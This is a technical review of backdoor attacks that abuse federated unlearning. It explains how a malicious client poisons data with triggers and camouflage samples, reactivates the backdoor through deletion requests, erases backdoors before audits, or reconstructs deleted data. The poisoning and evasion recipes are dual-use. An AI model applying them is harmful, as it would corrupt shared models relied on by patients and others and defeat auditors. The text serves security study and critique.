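# Backdoor attacks through unlearning requests in federated learning

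## Federated learning, backdoors and data deletion

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting parameters to a central server, which combines them into a shared global model. Owners sometimes withdraw data afterwards, and federated unlearning refers to methods for removing that data's influence from the global model.

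A malicious client can exploit these methods by preparing its training data so that an ordinary-looking deletion request later activates or strengthens a backdoor. A backdoor is planted behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer to any input containing a certain pattern. In *Badfu*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack of this kind in federated learning, using hospitals as their main example.

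Suppose three hospitals want a model that sorts chest X-rays into low-risk, follow-up and urgent cases. None may share its patients' images with the others. Hospital A holds 1,000 images, Hospital B 3,000 and Hospital C 6,000.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg). Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current global model to the clients, or to a random fraction of them where there are many. Each client trains that model on its own data for a few passes, using gradient descent, which moves the parameters in small steps that lower the error. The clients return their new parameters and the server averages them, with weights proportional to the number of training examples:

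$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ denotes the parameters that client $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ is the client's number of examples, $n$ is the total number of examples over all clients, and $K$ is the number of clients.

A real model has millions of parameters, but the arithmetic is the same for each. If one parameter is 0.50 when the round begins, and local training changes it to 0.80 at Hospital A, 0.40 at B and 0.60 at C, the new global value is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.56. Without A, it would have been about 0.533, so A shifted it by roughly 0.027. B and C start the next round from 0.56, so everything they compute from then on depends slightly on A's data. This is not a problem during training, but it becomes one when A asks for its data to be deleted.

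Two variants, FedSGD and FedProx, recur in the attack literature. In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient per round and the server averages the gradients. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's training objective to keep the local model close to the global one.

If someone had shuffled all 10,000 X-rays and dealt them out at random, each hospital's images would be a fair sample of the whole. Statisticians call such data IID, for independent and identically distributed. Real clients' data is rarely IID. A hospital that specialises in lung cancer, for example, will hold mostly urgent cases. Data that differs in distribution between clients is called non-IID, and the difference matters for security as well as accuracy. Lu and colleagues argue that a client holding most of the examples of one class has unusual influence over how the global model treats that class. They simulate uneven data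 either by giving each client a majority of its images from a few classes or by drawing the class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, in which one number controls how uneven the proportions are.

A dishonest client's influence also depends on how many clients there are. Cross-silo federated learning joins a few institutions, such as hospitals or banks, which typically take part throughout training, so a dishonest hospital among five contributes to every average. Cross-device federated learning joins very many phones or other small devices. McMahan and colleagues expected each phone to join only a few rounds a day, while charging and on an unmetered connection. A dishonest phone among a million therefore contributes to few averages, with a tiny weight in each, and later honest updates overwrite what it added.

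### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoored model classifies ordinary inputs normally and gives a fixed target label whenever the input carries the trigger. Lu and colleagues describe a malicious hospital that marks its own X-rays with a subtle pattern so that the shared model always rates them as low-risk. The hospital might do this to reduce scrutiny from insurance auditors or to move high-risk patients to other facilities.

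Triggers can be changes to an image or added text. BadNets stamps a small patch, typically three pixels by three, in the corner of an image. Blended mixes a faint, watermark-like pattern into the whole image, which makes the trigger harder to see. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues altered a few pixels so that a model read a stop sign as a 120 km/h speed limit. For film reviews, they used an irrelevant sentence about a man with black eyes and a pink nose, which made the model classify a negative review as positive.

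A client can plant a backdoor by poisoning its data. It adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels to the target and then trains as the protocol prescribes. It can also tamper with the update it sends. Hospital A's weight in the average is 0.1, so A could multiply its change by ten to cancel the dilution. However, an update ten times the usual size is conspicuous, and Lu and colleagues rely on poisoned data alone.

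Two numbers describe the result. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that receive the target label, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, $\tau$ for the trigger, $y_t$ for the target label and $D_{\text{test}}$ for the test set,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}} : y \neq y_t,\ \mathcal{M}(x+\tau)=y_t\}}{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}} : y \neq y_t\}}$$

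$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}} : \mathcal{M}(x)=y\}}{\#D_{\text{test}}}$$

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify X-rays as low-risk, and the test set contains 1,000 X-rays, 400 of which really are low-risk. The tester leaves those 400 out when measuring the attack, because an accurate model with no backdoor would also label them low-risk, and counting them would inflate the attack success rate (ASR). The tester then adds the trigger to the other 600. If the model classifies 540 of them as low-risk, the ASR is 90%. If it also classifies 870 of the 1,000 X-rays correctly without the trigger, its clean accuracy is 87%.

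Any imperfect model will sometimes misclassify a marked image into the target class, so an ASR above zero does not alone prove a backdoor. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 87% to 100% of triggered inputs in the poisoned models, and on 0% to 9% in models retrained without the attacker.

Some attacks in this literature use no trigger and aim for targeted misclassification, in which the model mislabels specific inputs chosen by the attacker. For these attacks, ASR is the share of the chosen inputs that the model mislabels.

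### What a deletion request asks for

A hospital may want its data removed from the model because patients have withdrawn consent, as data-protection law in several places entitles them to do. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, note that some of the data may also have become outdated or turned out to be wrong or poisoned. The data named in the request is called the forget set. Success is measured against the model that the clients would have trained without it.

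An unlearning request can cover all of a client's data or only part of it. In a client-level request, Hospital A leaves the federation and the server removes the influence of all 1,000 of its images. In a sample-level request, Hospital A stays but asks the server to remove the influence of, for example, 50 patients. Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *f-fum*, also distinguish client-level from data-level deletion, and note that the client remains active in the federation under data-level deletion. An attacker whose plan depends on leaving some poisoned data behind needs a sample-level request.

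In feature unlearning, the client keeps all its samples but asks for one part of each to be removed, such as the strip of an X-ray that shows a scanner's serial number or the marital status field in a table. In *Ferrari*, Gu, Ong and colleagues (2024) write the input as a list of values $x[j]$ and a feature $\mathcal{F}$ as a set of positions in that list, so the forget set consists of the fragments $x[\mathcal{F}]$ from the client's samples.

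Checking such a deletion is difficult because nobody has a natural version of the data without the feature. When Gu and colleagues covered the mouth in face images with random noise, accuracy fell from about 96% to 76%, and with a black block it fell to 68%. Their method doesn't need data without the feature. It measures how much the model's output changes when small random changes are made to the feature, divided by the size of those changes, and trains the model until that ratio is low. The requesting client does this alone, on its own data, and the server then replaces the global model with the client's model without averaging in other clients' models. This is efficient but places a lot of trust in one client.

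Unlearning methods also differ in how closely their results match a model retrained without the deleted data. Exact unlearning means retraining without that data or using a procedure with an equivalent result. *FedUP* (2026) defines the requirement as producing a model statistically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model until it resembles the retrained one. Karimian and colleagues measure this resemblance by the gap between the two models' predictions, which must stay below some tolerance.

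Between a loose resemblance and full retraining lies a probabilistic guarantee that Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022), in *SIFU*, take from earlier work and adapt to whole clients. Let $\mathcal{M}(D)$ be the model trained on all the data, $\mathcal{M}(D_{-c})$ the model trained without client $c$, and $f$ a procedure that adds random noise. The method achieves $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $S$ of possible parameter values,

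$$P\big(f(\mathcal{M}(D))\in S\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P\big(f(\mathcal{M}(D_{-c}))\in S\big)+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that someone who inspected the final parameters could hardly tell whether the client had ever taken part.

All of these standards concern only the deleted data. If the remaining data is poisoned, even a model retrained on it flawlessly will be poisoned.

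### How a server carries out a request

The obvious shortcut is to subtract all of Hospital A's updates from the model. Wu and colleagues tried this with an attacker's updates to an image classifier. It removed the backdoor but cut test accuracy from 84% to 33%, because the other clients' later updates had built on the attacker's. They then trained the model to match the old model's outputs on images without the trigger, which brought accuracy back to 85%. The methods relevant to the attacks work differently.

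Retraining restarts from the initial model and runs federated averaging on the remaining data. If Hospital A has left, B and C repeat the whole training without it. If A has deleted 50 images, all three hospitals repeat the training, with A using its smaller dataset. This removes the forget set's influence because the new model is never trained on it, but every participant has to repeat its computation and communication, and communication is usually the scarcest resource in a federation.

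Most client-level methods are, according to Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Federated Unlearning*, ways of making that retraining faster. FedEraser, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, does it by correcting stored updates. During training the server saves the clients' updates at regular intervals. When A asks to leave, the server goes back to the start and rebuilds the model from the saved updates of B and C. Those updates still bear A's mark, because B and C computed them from models that A had helped to shape. So at each stored round B and C train briefly on the partly rebuilt model, and the server combines the length of the old update $U$ with the direction of the fresh one $\hat U$:

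$$\tilde U = \lVert U\rVert \, \frac{\hat U}{\lVert \hat U\rVert}$$

An old update of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and a fresh update of (0.1, 0) give a corrected update of (0.5, 0). The server averages the corrected updates, adds the result to the model and moves to the next stored round. If the server stores every second round and clients do half the usual local training, Liu and colleagues expect the process to run four times as fast as retraining.

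Liu and colleagues designed FedEraser to remove whole clients. It rebuilds the model without the departing client's participation or stored updates. Using it for a client that deletes only some of its samples therefore requires adapting the method, and results for the adapted version may not apply to the original.

FedEraser has other drawbacks. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason for a server to keep updates after applying them, and counted their short life as a privacy benefit. FedEraser loses that benefit because its server stores the updates. (Lu and colleagues say the clients store them, but in the original design the server does.) *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) objects that one client's departure imposes computation on all the others. Fraboni and colleagues point out that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

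FedU unlearns individual samples using influence estimates. An influence function uses the gradient of the loss and its curvature to approximate, without retraining, how the trained parameters would have differed if certain examples had been left out. As Lu and colleagues describe FedU, the requesting client estimates the influence of the samples it wants deleted, subtracts that from its local update and trains a little on its remaining data to preserve accuracy, while the other clients continue ordinary training. *A Study on Machine Unlearning* (Wang, 2024), a thesis by the method's first author, presents this division of labour as an advantage because the server never sees the data and the client that requests a deletion carries it out itself, so no other client has to run any unlearning operation.

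With SIFU the server rolls the model back, adds noise and retrains. Throughout training it measures how far each client shifts the average in each round, which for Hospital A in the example was 0.027. From these shifts it computes an upper bound on the client's total influence so far:

$$\Psi(n,c) = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} B^{(n-s-1)K}\,\Delta_c(\theta^s)$$

In this formula, $\Delta_c(\theta^s)$ is client $c$'s shift in round $s$, $K$ is now the number of local training steps per round, and $B$ describes how a disturbance grows or shrinks as training continues. When $c$ asks to leave, the server returns to the latest global model for which the bound was still within a set budget. It adds enough Gaussian noise to that model to satisfy the $(\epsilon,\delta)$ guarantee, then resumes federated averaging without $c$. If $B$ were 1 and A shifted the average by 0.027 every round, a server with a budget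 of 0.2 would return to the model after round 7. In Fraboni and colleagues' analysis, $B$ is above 1 for deep networks, so early contributions count for more with every later round and the server may have to go back further. SIFU, like FedEraser, removes whole clients. It extends a simpler method by the same group to handle a sequence of removal requests.

KNOT, which Su and Li published in 2023, limits how many clients must retrain after a deletion. The server groups clients into clusters and aggregates within each one, so only the affected cluster retrains. It also aggregates asynchronously, updating a model without waiting for the slowest client. The clustering is similar to SISA, an older method for centralised training that splits a dataset into shards, trains a model on each, and retrains only the model whose shard held the deleted example. Gu and colleagues class both KNOT and FedEraser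 as client-level methods.

### Robust aggregation and Neural Cleanse

Researchers usually test these attacks against two standard kinds of defence, neither designed for deletion requests. One kind, robust aggregation, replaces the weighted average with a rule that limits the effect of outlying updates. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, which would be 0.60 instead of 0.56 in the three-hospital round. The trimmed mean drops the extreme values at both ends before averaging, and Krum keeps the single update closest to its neighbours.

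Neural Cleanse examines a model after training. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs from other classes to that class. The method is based on the assumption that a planted trigger makes this change unusually small. It then converts the sizes of the changes into an anomaly index. Lu and colleagues used a version that counts a class as backdoored if its index is below −2.

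## What the malicious client can do and what the server can see

A malicious client can poison the data it trains on, choose or falsify the contents of the forget set, and manipulate the updates it sends in the unlearning rounds, which are the extra training rounds that the server runs to carry out a deletion and restore accuracy. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls nothing else, that the server aggregates as usual, and that the other clients are honest.

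### Poisoning the training data

In each round the server receives Hospital A's new parameters and the number of images used to train them, but not the images or their labels. Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2023) note in *Get Rid Of Your Trail* that researchers usually assume the server can neither validate the clients' training data nor control how they train. If A stamps a trigger on some of its X-rays and relabels them as low-risk, the server receives only their effect on A's parameters, mixed with the effect of the unaltered X-rays.

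Lu and colleagues argue that such updates are indistinguishable from normal ones, because the attacker trains exactly as the protocol prescribes and doesn't inflate the result. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly, because their two measures, clean accuracy and ASR, describe the global model and not how far the attacker's updates are from everyone else's. Non-IID data probably helps the attacker. When one hospital sees mostly cancer patients and another mostly healthy people, honest clients' updates already differ widely, so an odd one stands out less.

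### Choosing the forget set

How much the server learns from a deletion request depends on who does the deleting. In a client-level request under FedEraser or SIFU, the server works largely from its own records, and the departing client decides little beyond whether and when to leave. In a sample-level request, the client has most of the control. Under retraining and FedU, Hospital A removes its own samples, so the server may know that A wants to delete 50 images but never sees them. It can't tell what the images show, whether A ever trained on them, or whether A has stopped using them.

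An attacker can fill the forget set with samples it planted for later deletion. In BadFU, the attack by Lu and colleagues, these are camouflage samples. They carry the trigger but keep their true labels, which hides the backdoor until the client deletes them.

The forget set can also contain no poisoned samples. *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu et al., 2024; not the paper that introduced FedEraser) describes an attack in which the attacker poisons nothing and only picks which of its own samples to delete. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) plant a weak signal during training and then exploit deletion requests whose forget set contains no poison.

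Finally, the client can lie about what it is deleting. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack in which the client alters the features of the samples in its request so that the model unlearns more than it should.

Suppose a server could confirm that every sample in a forget set had been part of training, in exactly that form. It could then reject FedMUA's altered samples. It would still accept BadFU's camouflage samples, because the client did train on them, and it would accept the innocent forget sets too.

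### Manipulating the unlearning rounds

In the unlearning rounds, the server again sees one set of parameters from each client, but it has less basis for judging them because an update that removes the influence of some data should look different from an ordinary training update. A server that rejected every unusual update would also reject honest deletions. The feature-unlearning method of Gu and colleagues skips the averaging step, so nothing dilutes a manipulated update.

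The timing also favours the attacker. Alam and colleagues note that backdoors in federated learning tend to fade once the attacker stops renewing them. Unlearning usually happens late, often after the main training has finished, so there may be few honest rounds left to weaken a backdoor added then.

*Malicious Forgetting* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Fusion backdoor, an attack on active federated unlearning, in which clients take part in removing their data's influence. Malicious clients prepare a compact backdoor during training, pose as privacy-conscious users who want some of their data removed, and merge the backdoor into the model during the limited rounds of unlearning.

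### What secure aggregation hides as well

So far the server has been able to see each client's update. With secure aggregation, a form of encryption, it can see only the sum of the updates. This protects clients against a server that might try to reconstruct their data.

In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number that one of them adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. In the three-hospital round, the weighted contributions to the parameter were 0.08 from A, 0.12 from B and 0.36 from C. If A and B share the number 5, A and C share 1, and B and C share 2, the server receives 6.08 from A, −2.88 from B and −2.64 from C. None of these numbers alone reveals a client's contribution, but they add up to the correct total of 0.56.

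The server can no longer compute a median, a trimmed mean or a Krum score in the ordinary way, because all three need the separate updates. It also cannot detect that one hospital's update is unusually large. The defence that Chen and colleagues propose against FedMUA has the same problem, because it looks for clients whose gradient updates are much larger than the others' in the early rounds.

Secure aggregation also limits which unlearning methods a federation can use. FedEraser and SIFU depend on tracking each client's updates, so neither works as designed if the server sees only sums. Retraining and FedU need only the average, so they suit secure aggregation better, but they are also the methods that rely on the requesting client to carry out a sample-level deletion. A federation that adopts secure aggregation for privacy may therefore have the least oversight of deletion requests.

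The term "secure aggregation" can be misleading in this literature. Lu and colleagues use it as a label for their tests of the median and the trimmed mean, which involve no encryption and in which the server sees every update.

### Backdoors, targeted misclassification and general damage

An attacker who abuses deletion may want one of several results, and a test for one can miss the others. A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger, while targeted misclassification affects only the records the attacker chose in advance. General damage makes the model worse for everyone or for a whole class. Lu and colleagues give the example of over-unlearning attacks, which add noise to the data in the deletion request so that the model also loses useful knowledge.

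FedMUA is a targeted misclassification attack. In Chen and colleagues' example, several competing banks train a credit-rating model together, and one of them submits malicious unlearning requests so that a particular customer of another bank drops from a high rating to a low one. An explicit goal of the attack is to keep predictions for everyone else the same. Lu and colleagues misdescribe FedMUA when they group it with attacks that degrade the model and write of a "performance collapse".

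Which test is useful depends on this distinction. A server that tracks clean accuracy on a test set would notice severe general damage. It would probably miss FedMUA, because one customer's rating barely changes an average over thousands. Neural Cleanse wouldn't help either, since it searches for a trigger and FedMUA doesn't use one. To detect the attack, someone would have to compare individual predictions before and after the deletion, ideally including the victim's.

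### What three attacks assume

The table lists what each attack requires. The Fusion backdoor entry is based on the paper's abstract, which is specific about the attack's timing but not about the attackers' resources.

| | BadFU | FedMUA | Fusion backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | One, among five clients by default | One or more; more attackers make it stronger | Several, with coordinated updates |
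| Knowledge of other clients | None of their data or local models | The victim's features; otherwise none of their data or models | Not specified in the abstract |
| Data needed | A majority of samples with the target label, plus a small set covering every class | Own training samples that strongly influence the prediction for the victim | Not specified in the abstract |
| Did the client really train on the forget set? | Yes | On the original samples, but not necessarily on the altered features | The request names some of the client's data; the abstract gives no further condition |
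| Goal | Backdoor that becomes active after deletion | Misclassification of a chosen person, with no trigger | Backdoor that enters the model during unlearning |

BadFU needs only one malicious client, which is a modest requirement for a federation of institutions. A participating hospital need not be dishonest itself, since an intruder who took over its training system would have the same powers. But one client among five has a lot of influence, supplying 20% of every average if all five hold equal amounts of data. Lu and colleagues say that the attack could in principle extend to large federations of phones with more advanced poisoning, but they didn't test this.

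Poisoned images also make up a larger share of the malicious client's data than of the full training set. In the tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker put the trigger into 850 images, or 1.7% of the 50,000 that the clients trained on in total. If the images were divided equally, each client would hold 10,000, and the 850 would be 8.5% of the attacker's data. Poisoning on this scale might be hard to spot from the server, but anyone who could inspect the client's own dataset would be looking at a sizeable share of poisoned images.

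The assumption about classes restricts which clients can carry out the attack. Lu and colleagues write that the attacker's data "contains a majority of samples with the target label", which could mean either that most of the client's data belongs to that class or that the client holds most of the federation's examples of it. They justify the assumption by pointing out that hospitals specialise, but the speciality has to match the target label. A hospital that wants marked X-rays to be classified as low-risk should hold mostly low-risk X-rays, as a screening clinic might. A lung-cancer centre, with mostly urgent cases, would be badly placed to do it. The attack also worked when the researchers distributed the data by Dirichlet sampling, so a fixed majority may not be essential, but they don't report how much of the target class the attacker held in those runs.

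The assumption of a small auxiliary set with examples from every class is easier to accept. For an X-ray model with three classes, the set needs only a few cases of each, which almost any hospital would have. The assumption would be harder to satisfy in a task with hundreds of rare categories.

FedMUA requires the attacker to have the victim's record or a close approximation to it, and federated learning is supposed to prevent that kind of access. Chen and colleagues state that the attacker knows which user it intends to harm, but the method also needs the record because it selects training samples by their influence on the prediction for the victim, and then moves their features towards the victim's. A bank might have such a record if the victim had once applied for a loan there, since applicants give much the same information to every lender. It is less likely to have one for someone who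 has never applied, and a hospital would rarely have another hospital's scan of a patient.

Chen and colleagues also describe the attack as black-box, meaning that the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters. This is hard to reconcile with their description of federated learning, in which every client downloads the global model before training. Alam and colleagues make the more conventional assumption that a malicious client can inspect every parameter it receives. The black-box claim therefore does little to make FedMUA more realistic, because a client in an ordinary federation already has the model, while the victim's data is hard to get.

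All three attacks also require a channel for deleting part of a client's data. Lu and colleagues base theirs on deletion rights under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act. A legal right to deletion doesn't mean that a federation lets a client name individual samples and runs unlearning rounds for them. Lu and colleagues identify no system in use that does so and document no real attack. Their malicious hospital is hypothetical, and their evidence comes from simulations with public image datasets. The simulations show that the attack works if the channel exists, but not how many federations have one or whether anyone has abused it.

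### Deleting the evidence

An attacker can also use a deletion request to remove a backdoor. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor that is active from the start. The attacker uses it and then, perhaps just before an audit, asks the model's provider to forget some of the poisoned samples. To prepare, the attacker rehearses both steps on a substitute model and chooses a trigger that works well before the deletion and poorly after it. The request covers only a small part of the data because a mass deletion could attract attention.

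Song and colleagues report that unlearning significantly weakened or removed the backdoor in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An auditor who examined only the current model might then find little sign of it, although a saved copy of the earlier model would still contain the backdoor.

Song and colleagues study a setting that isn't federated. The attacker contributes data to a provider that trains the model centrally and can look at the samples in an unlearning request. Song and colleagues leave all labels correct partly because they expect a provider to become suspicious if someone asks it to forget mislabelled samples. A federated server that never sees the samples couldn't check their labels.

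In federated learning, the attacker may not need an unlearning request. Alam and colleagues study a compromised client that plants a backdoor, uses it and later removes it through its ordinary training updates, so a log of deletion requests would contain no sign of the removal. Training the model only to forget the trigger can damage its other abilities and push the client's update far from the global model, which the server might notice. The client therefore also trains to preserve performance on the legitimate task and limits how much it unlearns beyond the trigger. Alam and colleagues report that this method removed backdoors from image classifiers in every configuration they tried, without alerting the server.

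### Retaliation against a client that asks for deletion

The attacker can also be someone other than the client requesting unlearning. In *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage*, Sheng, Bao and colleagues (2026) consider a client that resents another's departure. Unlearning interrupts training, uses the remaining clients' time and computation, and may leave them with a worse model.

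The retaliating client has only its own data and the global models that the server sends to everyone, and it doesn't know which unlearning method the server uses. But it can compare the global models from before and after the deletion, and the difference carries information about what the server removed. The client simulates the whole process on synthetic data and trains classifiers to recognise, from the two models' predictions, whether a record belonged to the departed client. It then generates artificial records and refines those that the classifiers pick out, until it has an approximate copy of the deleted data. Throughout this stage, it behaves honestly towards the server.

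The malicious client can use its reconstructed copy of the departed client's records in two ways. In the anti-unlearning attack, it trains heavily on those records so that the global model learns them again. In the discrimination-unlearning attack, it trains the model to get those records wrong while still performing well on the malicious client's own data, so that the model treats people similar to those in the departed client's records worse than others.

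Sheng and colleagues tested both attacks on records of shopping habits and places visited. After full retraining on the shopping data, the model classified 57.8% of the deleted records correctly, and the anti-unlearning attack raised this to 97.5%. The accuracy of a separate test for whether a record had been in the training set rose only from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 60%. The model had clearly recovered much of what could be learned from the deleted data, but the evidence that it had memorised the individual records again is weaker. In the discrimination attack, after unlearning with FedEraser, accuracy on the deleted shopping records fell from 62.1% to 49.4%, while accuracy on ordinary test data fell only from 63.5% to 61.0%.

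Exact unlearning did not protect against the leak. On all four datasets in the comparison, the classifiers identified deleted records most accurately when the server had retrained from scratch, reaching 80.4% on the shopping data compared with 78.6% for FedEraser. This is probably because a more thorough deletion leaves a clearer difference between the two models.

The reconstruction applies more narrowly than these figures suggest. Each record in the two main datasets is a list of a few hundred yes-or-no answers, such as whether someone bought a certain product, and the method improves its guesses by flipping individual answers. For images, Sheng and colleagues tested only the step that recognises deleted samples, and they gave the attacker a suitable local dataset to practise on. Their results don't show that a hospital could rebuild another hospital's deleted X-rays.

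## Reactivating a hidden backdoor by deleting the data that masks it

In BadFU, the attacker masks a backdoor with a second group of training samples and then asks the server to delete that group. The method began in centralised machine learning, where users upload their data to one provider. Most of BadFU's parts come from three earlier attacks: Hidden Poison, BAMU and UBA-Inf.

### Hidden Poison

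*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the two-stage attack. The attacker first adds two small sets of samples to the provider's training data. The poison set would make the model learn a mistake, but the camouflage set cancels that effect, so a model trained on both behaves much as it would have without either. Later the attacker asks the provider to delete the camouflage set, and the mistake appears when the provider retrains on the remaining data.

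In this first version, the attack made the model misclassify one chosen image and used no trigger. Di and colleagues imagine a social media platform that filters images automatically, and an attacker who wants a damaging picture of a politician to pass as safe just before an election. Ordinary poisoning takes effect as soon as the provider deploys the model, and the attacker has little control over when that happens. With camouflage, the attacker chooses when the attack takes effect by sending the deletion request.

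In the simplest case the cancellation is exact. Suppose a classifier has two labels, +1 and −1, and gives input $x$ a score $f(x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Let the training loss be $-y f(x,\theta)$, which is low when the score has the same sign as the label $y$. For every poison sample $(x_i, y_i)$ the attacker adds the same input with the opposite label. The two losses add up to

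$$-y_i f(x_i,\theta) - (-y_i) f(x_i,\theta) = 0$$

whatever the parameters are. The pair adds nothing to the total loss or to its gradient, so training proceeds exactly as it would on the clean data. If the provider then deletes one member of each pair, the other acts at full strength.

This version works only for two classes and a linear loss. It is also easy to catch, because the camouflage samples have wrong labels and a provider could discard any image that appears with both labels. For neural networks, Di and colleagues used gradient matching. They took correctly labelled images and changed each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose the changes so that the gradient from these images pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would train the model to classify the attacked image correctly. Someone inspecting the camouflage would see ordinary pictures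 with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, counting only runs in which the poison worked without camouflage, the camouflage worked at least 70% of the time for four network architectures and about 30% for two others. These rates are rough because each setting had only three to ten runs. The attack also requires a lot of information, since the attacker must compute gradients on a trained model. Di and colleagues left backdoors to future work.

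### BAMU and UBA-Inf

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to backdoors, with an attack that later papers call BAMU. Its camouflage is much simpler, and the attacker needs no gradients and no knowledge of the model or of anyone else's data. Backdoor and camouflage samples both carry the trigger, but a backdoor sample has the target label, while a camouflage sample, which the paper calls a mitigation sample, keeps its true label.

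They also measured how the ASR changed as the attacker had the camouflage deleted gradually. On CIFAR-10, with 300 backdoor samples and 100 camouflage samples, the ASR was 0.45% before any deletions. It was still only 5.24% after the provider had deleted half the camouflage and retrained, but it reached 57.87% after 90 deletions and 77.66% after all 100. Over four image datasets, the first half of the deletions raised the ASR by an average of 9.6 percentage points and the second half by 72. A provider that tested the model after the first few requests, even with the right trigger, could easily conclude that they were harmless.

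BAMU also works when the provider uses SISA, the sharded form of retraining, but it needs more samples. With nine shards on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used 1,500 backdoor samples, where 300 had been enough without sharding. They call this growth exponential in their introduction and almost linear in their results, and the figures fit the latter. Sharding also lowered the clean accuracy of the provider's model from about 87% to 78%.

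BAMU was tested only on full retraining and on SISA. *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) designs camouflage for approximate unlearning. It starts with correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, taken from every class except the target. It then uses influence functions to find tiny pixel changes that make each image better at suppressing the backdoor. The attacker can't compute these influences on the provider's model, so it uses a substitute model (a publicly available network in the tests) and an auxiliary dataset a tenth the size of the training set.

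Huang and colleagues compared UBA-Inf and BAMU on CIFAR-10. Before any deletion, the attack success rate was 21.94% for UBA-Inf and 36.71% for BAMU, so UBA-Inf hid the backdoor better. After full retraining, both reached 100%. Approximate unlearning reactivated UBA-Inf's backdoor more strongly than BAMU's. After PUMA, which estimates and removes the influence of the deleted samples, UBA-Inf reached 80.44% and BAMU 50.10%. After GBU, which adjusts the model using gradients, the rates were 83.60% and 52.53%.

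Their comparison on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is harder to accept. They report that BAMU failed to hide the backdoor, with an ASR of 90.14% before deletion, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured 4.84%. Part of the reason may be that Zhang and colleagues used three camouflage samples for every backdoor sample on MNIST, while Huang and colleagues normally allowed at most two.

UBA-Inf also addressed how backdoors fade. In a service that kept training on new, clean data, an ordinary backdoor's attack success rate fell below 50% about 20 epochs (passes over the data) after the attacker stopped adding samples. When the attacker revived a fading backdoor by deleting its camouflage, the success rate stayed above 50% for about 80 epochs. This would matter for a federation that keeps training after a deletion, but nobody has repeated the test in a federated setting.

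A later centralised attack, *ReVeil* (2025), dispenses with access to the provider's model when it prepares its poison and camouflage samples.

### How BadFU works

Lu and colleagues brought the idea to federated learning with BadFU. They contrast it with UBA-Inf and stress that their camouflage needs no influence calculations or substitute model. BadFU's camouflage is essentially the same as BAMU's, which didn't need them either. The new part is the federated setting, where one client's poisoned data has to influence a model that the server builds by averaging everyone's updates. The camouflage has to still hide the backdoor after that averaging, and the deletion has to go through a federated unlearning method.

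Suppose Hospital A wants the shared model to rate any X-ray with a certain faint mark as low-risk. It picks a small set of images that includes low-risk, follow-up and urgent cases, draws two non-overlapping groups from it, and adds the mark to every image in both. It changes every label in the first group to low-risk to create the backdoor samples, and keeps the original labels in the second group to create the camouflage samples. It then adds both groups to its training data.

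From then on Hospital A follows the protocol. In every round it trains on all its data, and its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_A}\ell(x,y)}_{\text{clean}} + \underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{bd}}\ell(x+\tau,y_t)}_{\text{backdoor}} + \underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(x+\tau,y)}_{\text{camouflage}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\tau$ is the trigger and $y_t$ is the target label. $D_A$ holds the hospital's ordinary images, and $D_{bd}$ and $D_c$ hold the originals of the backdoor and camouflage samples. The clean part keeps the model useful. The backdoor part trains it to label marked images low-risk, and the camouflage part trains it to ignore the mark.

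Lu and colleagues considered and rejected camouflage whose gradient would exactly oppose the backdoor's, much as in Hidden Poison. The local model changes in every round, which changes the gradient, so a fixed set of images can't keep matching it. Correctly labelled images with the trigger counteract the backdoor at every stage of training, though they don't cancel it exactly.

The server then combines the clients' contributions. With FedSGD, the change to the global model in one round is

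$$\Delta\mathcal{M} = -\eta\Big(\sum_{k} p_k \nabla\mathcal{L}_k^{\text{clean}} + p_A\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{bd}+\nabla\mathcal{L}_c\big)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the server's step size and $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of the data, which was 0.1 for Hospital A. The first sum must contain only the clean losses. Lu and colleagues print each client's full loss there, which would count the backdoor and camouflage terms twice.

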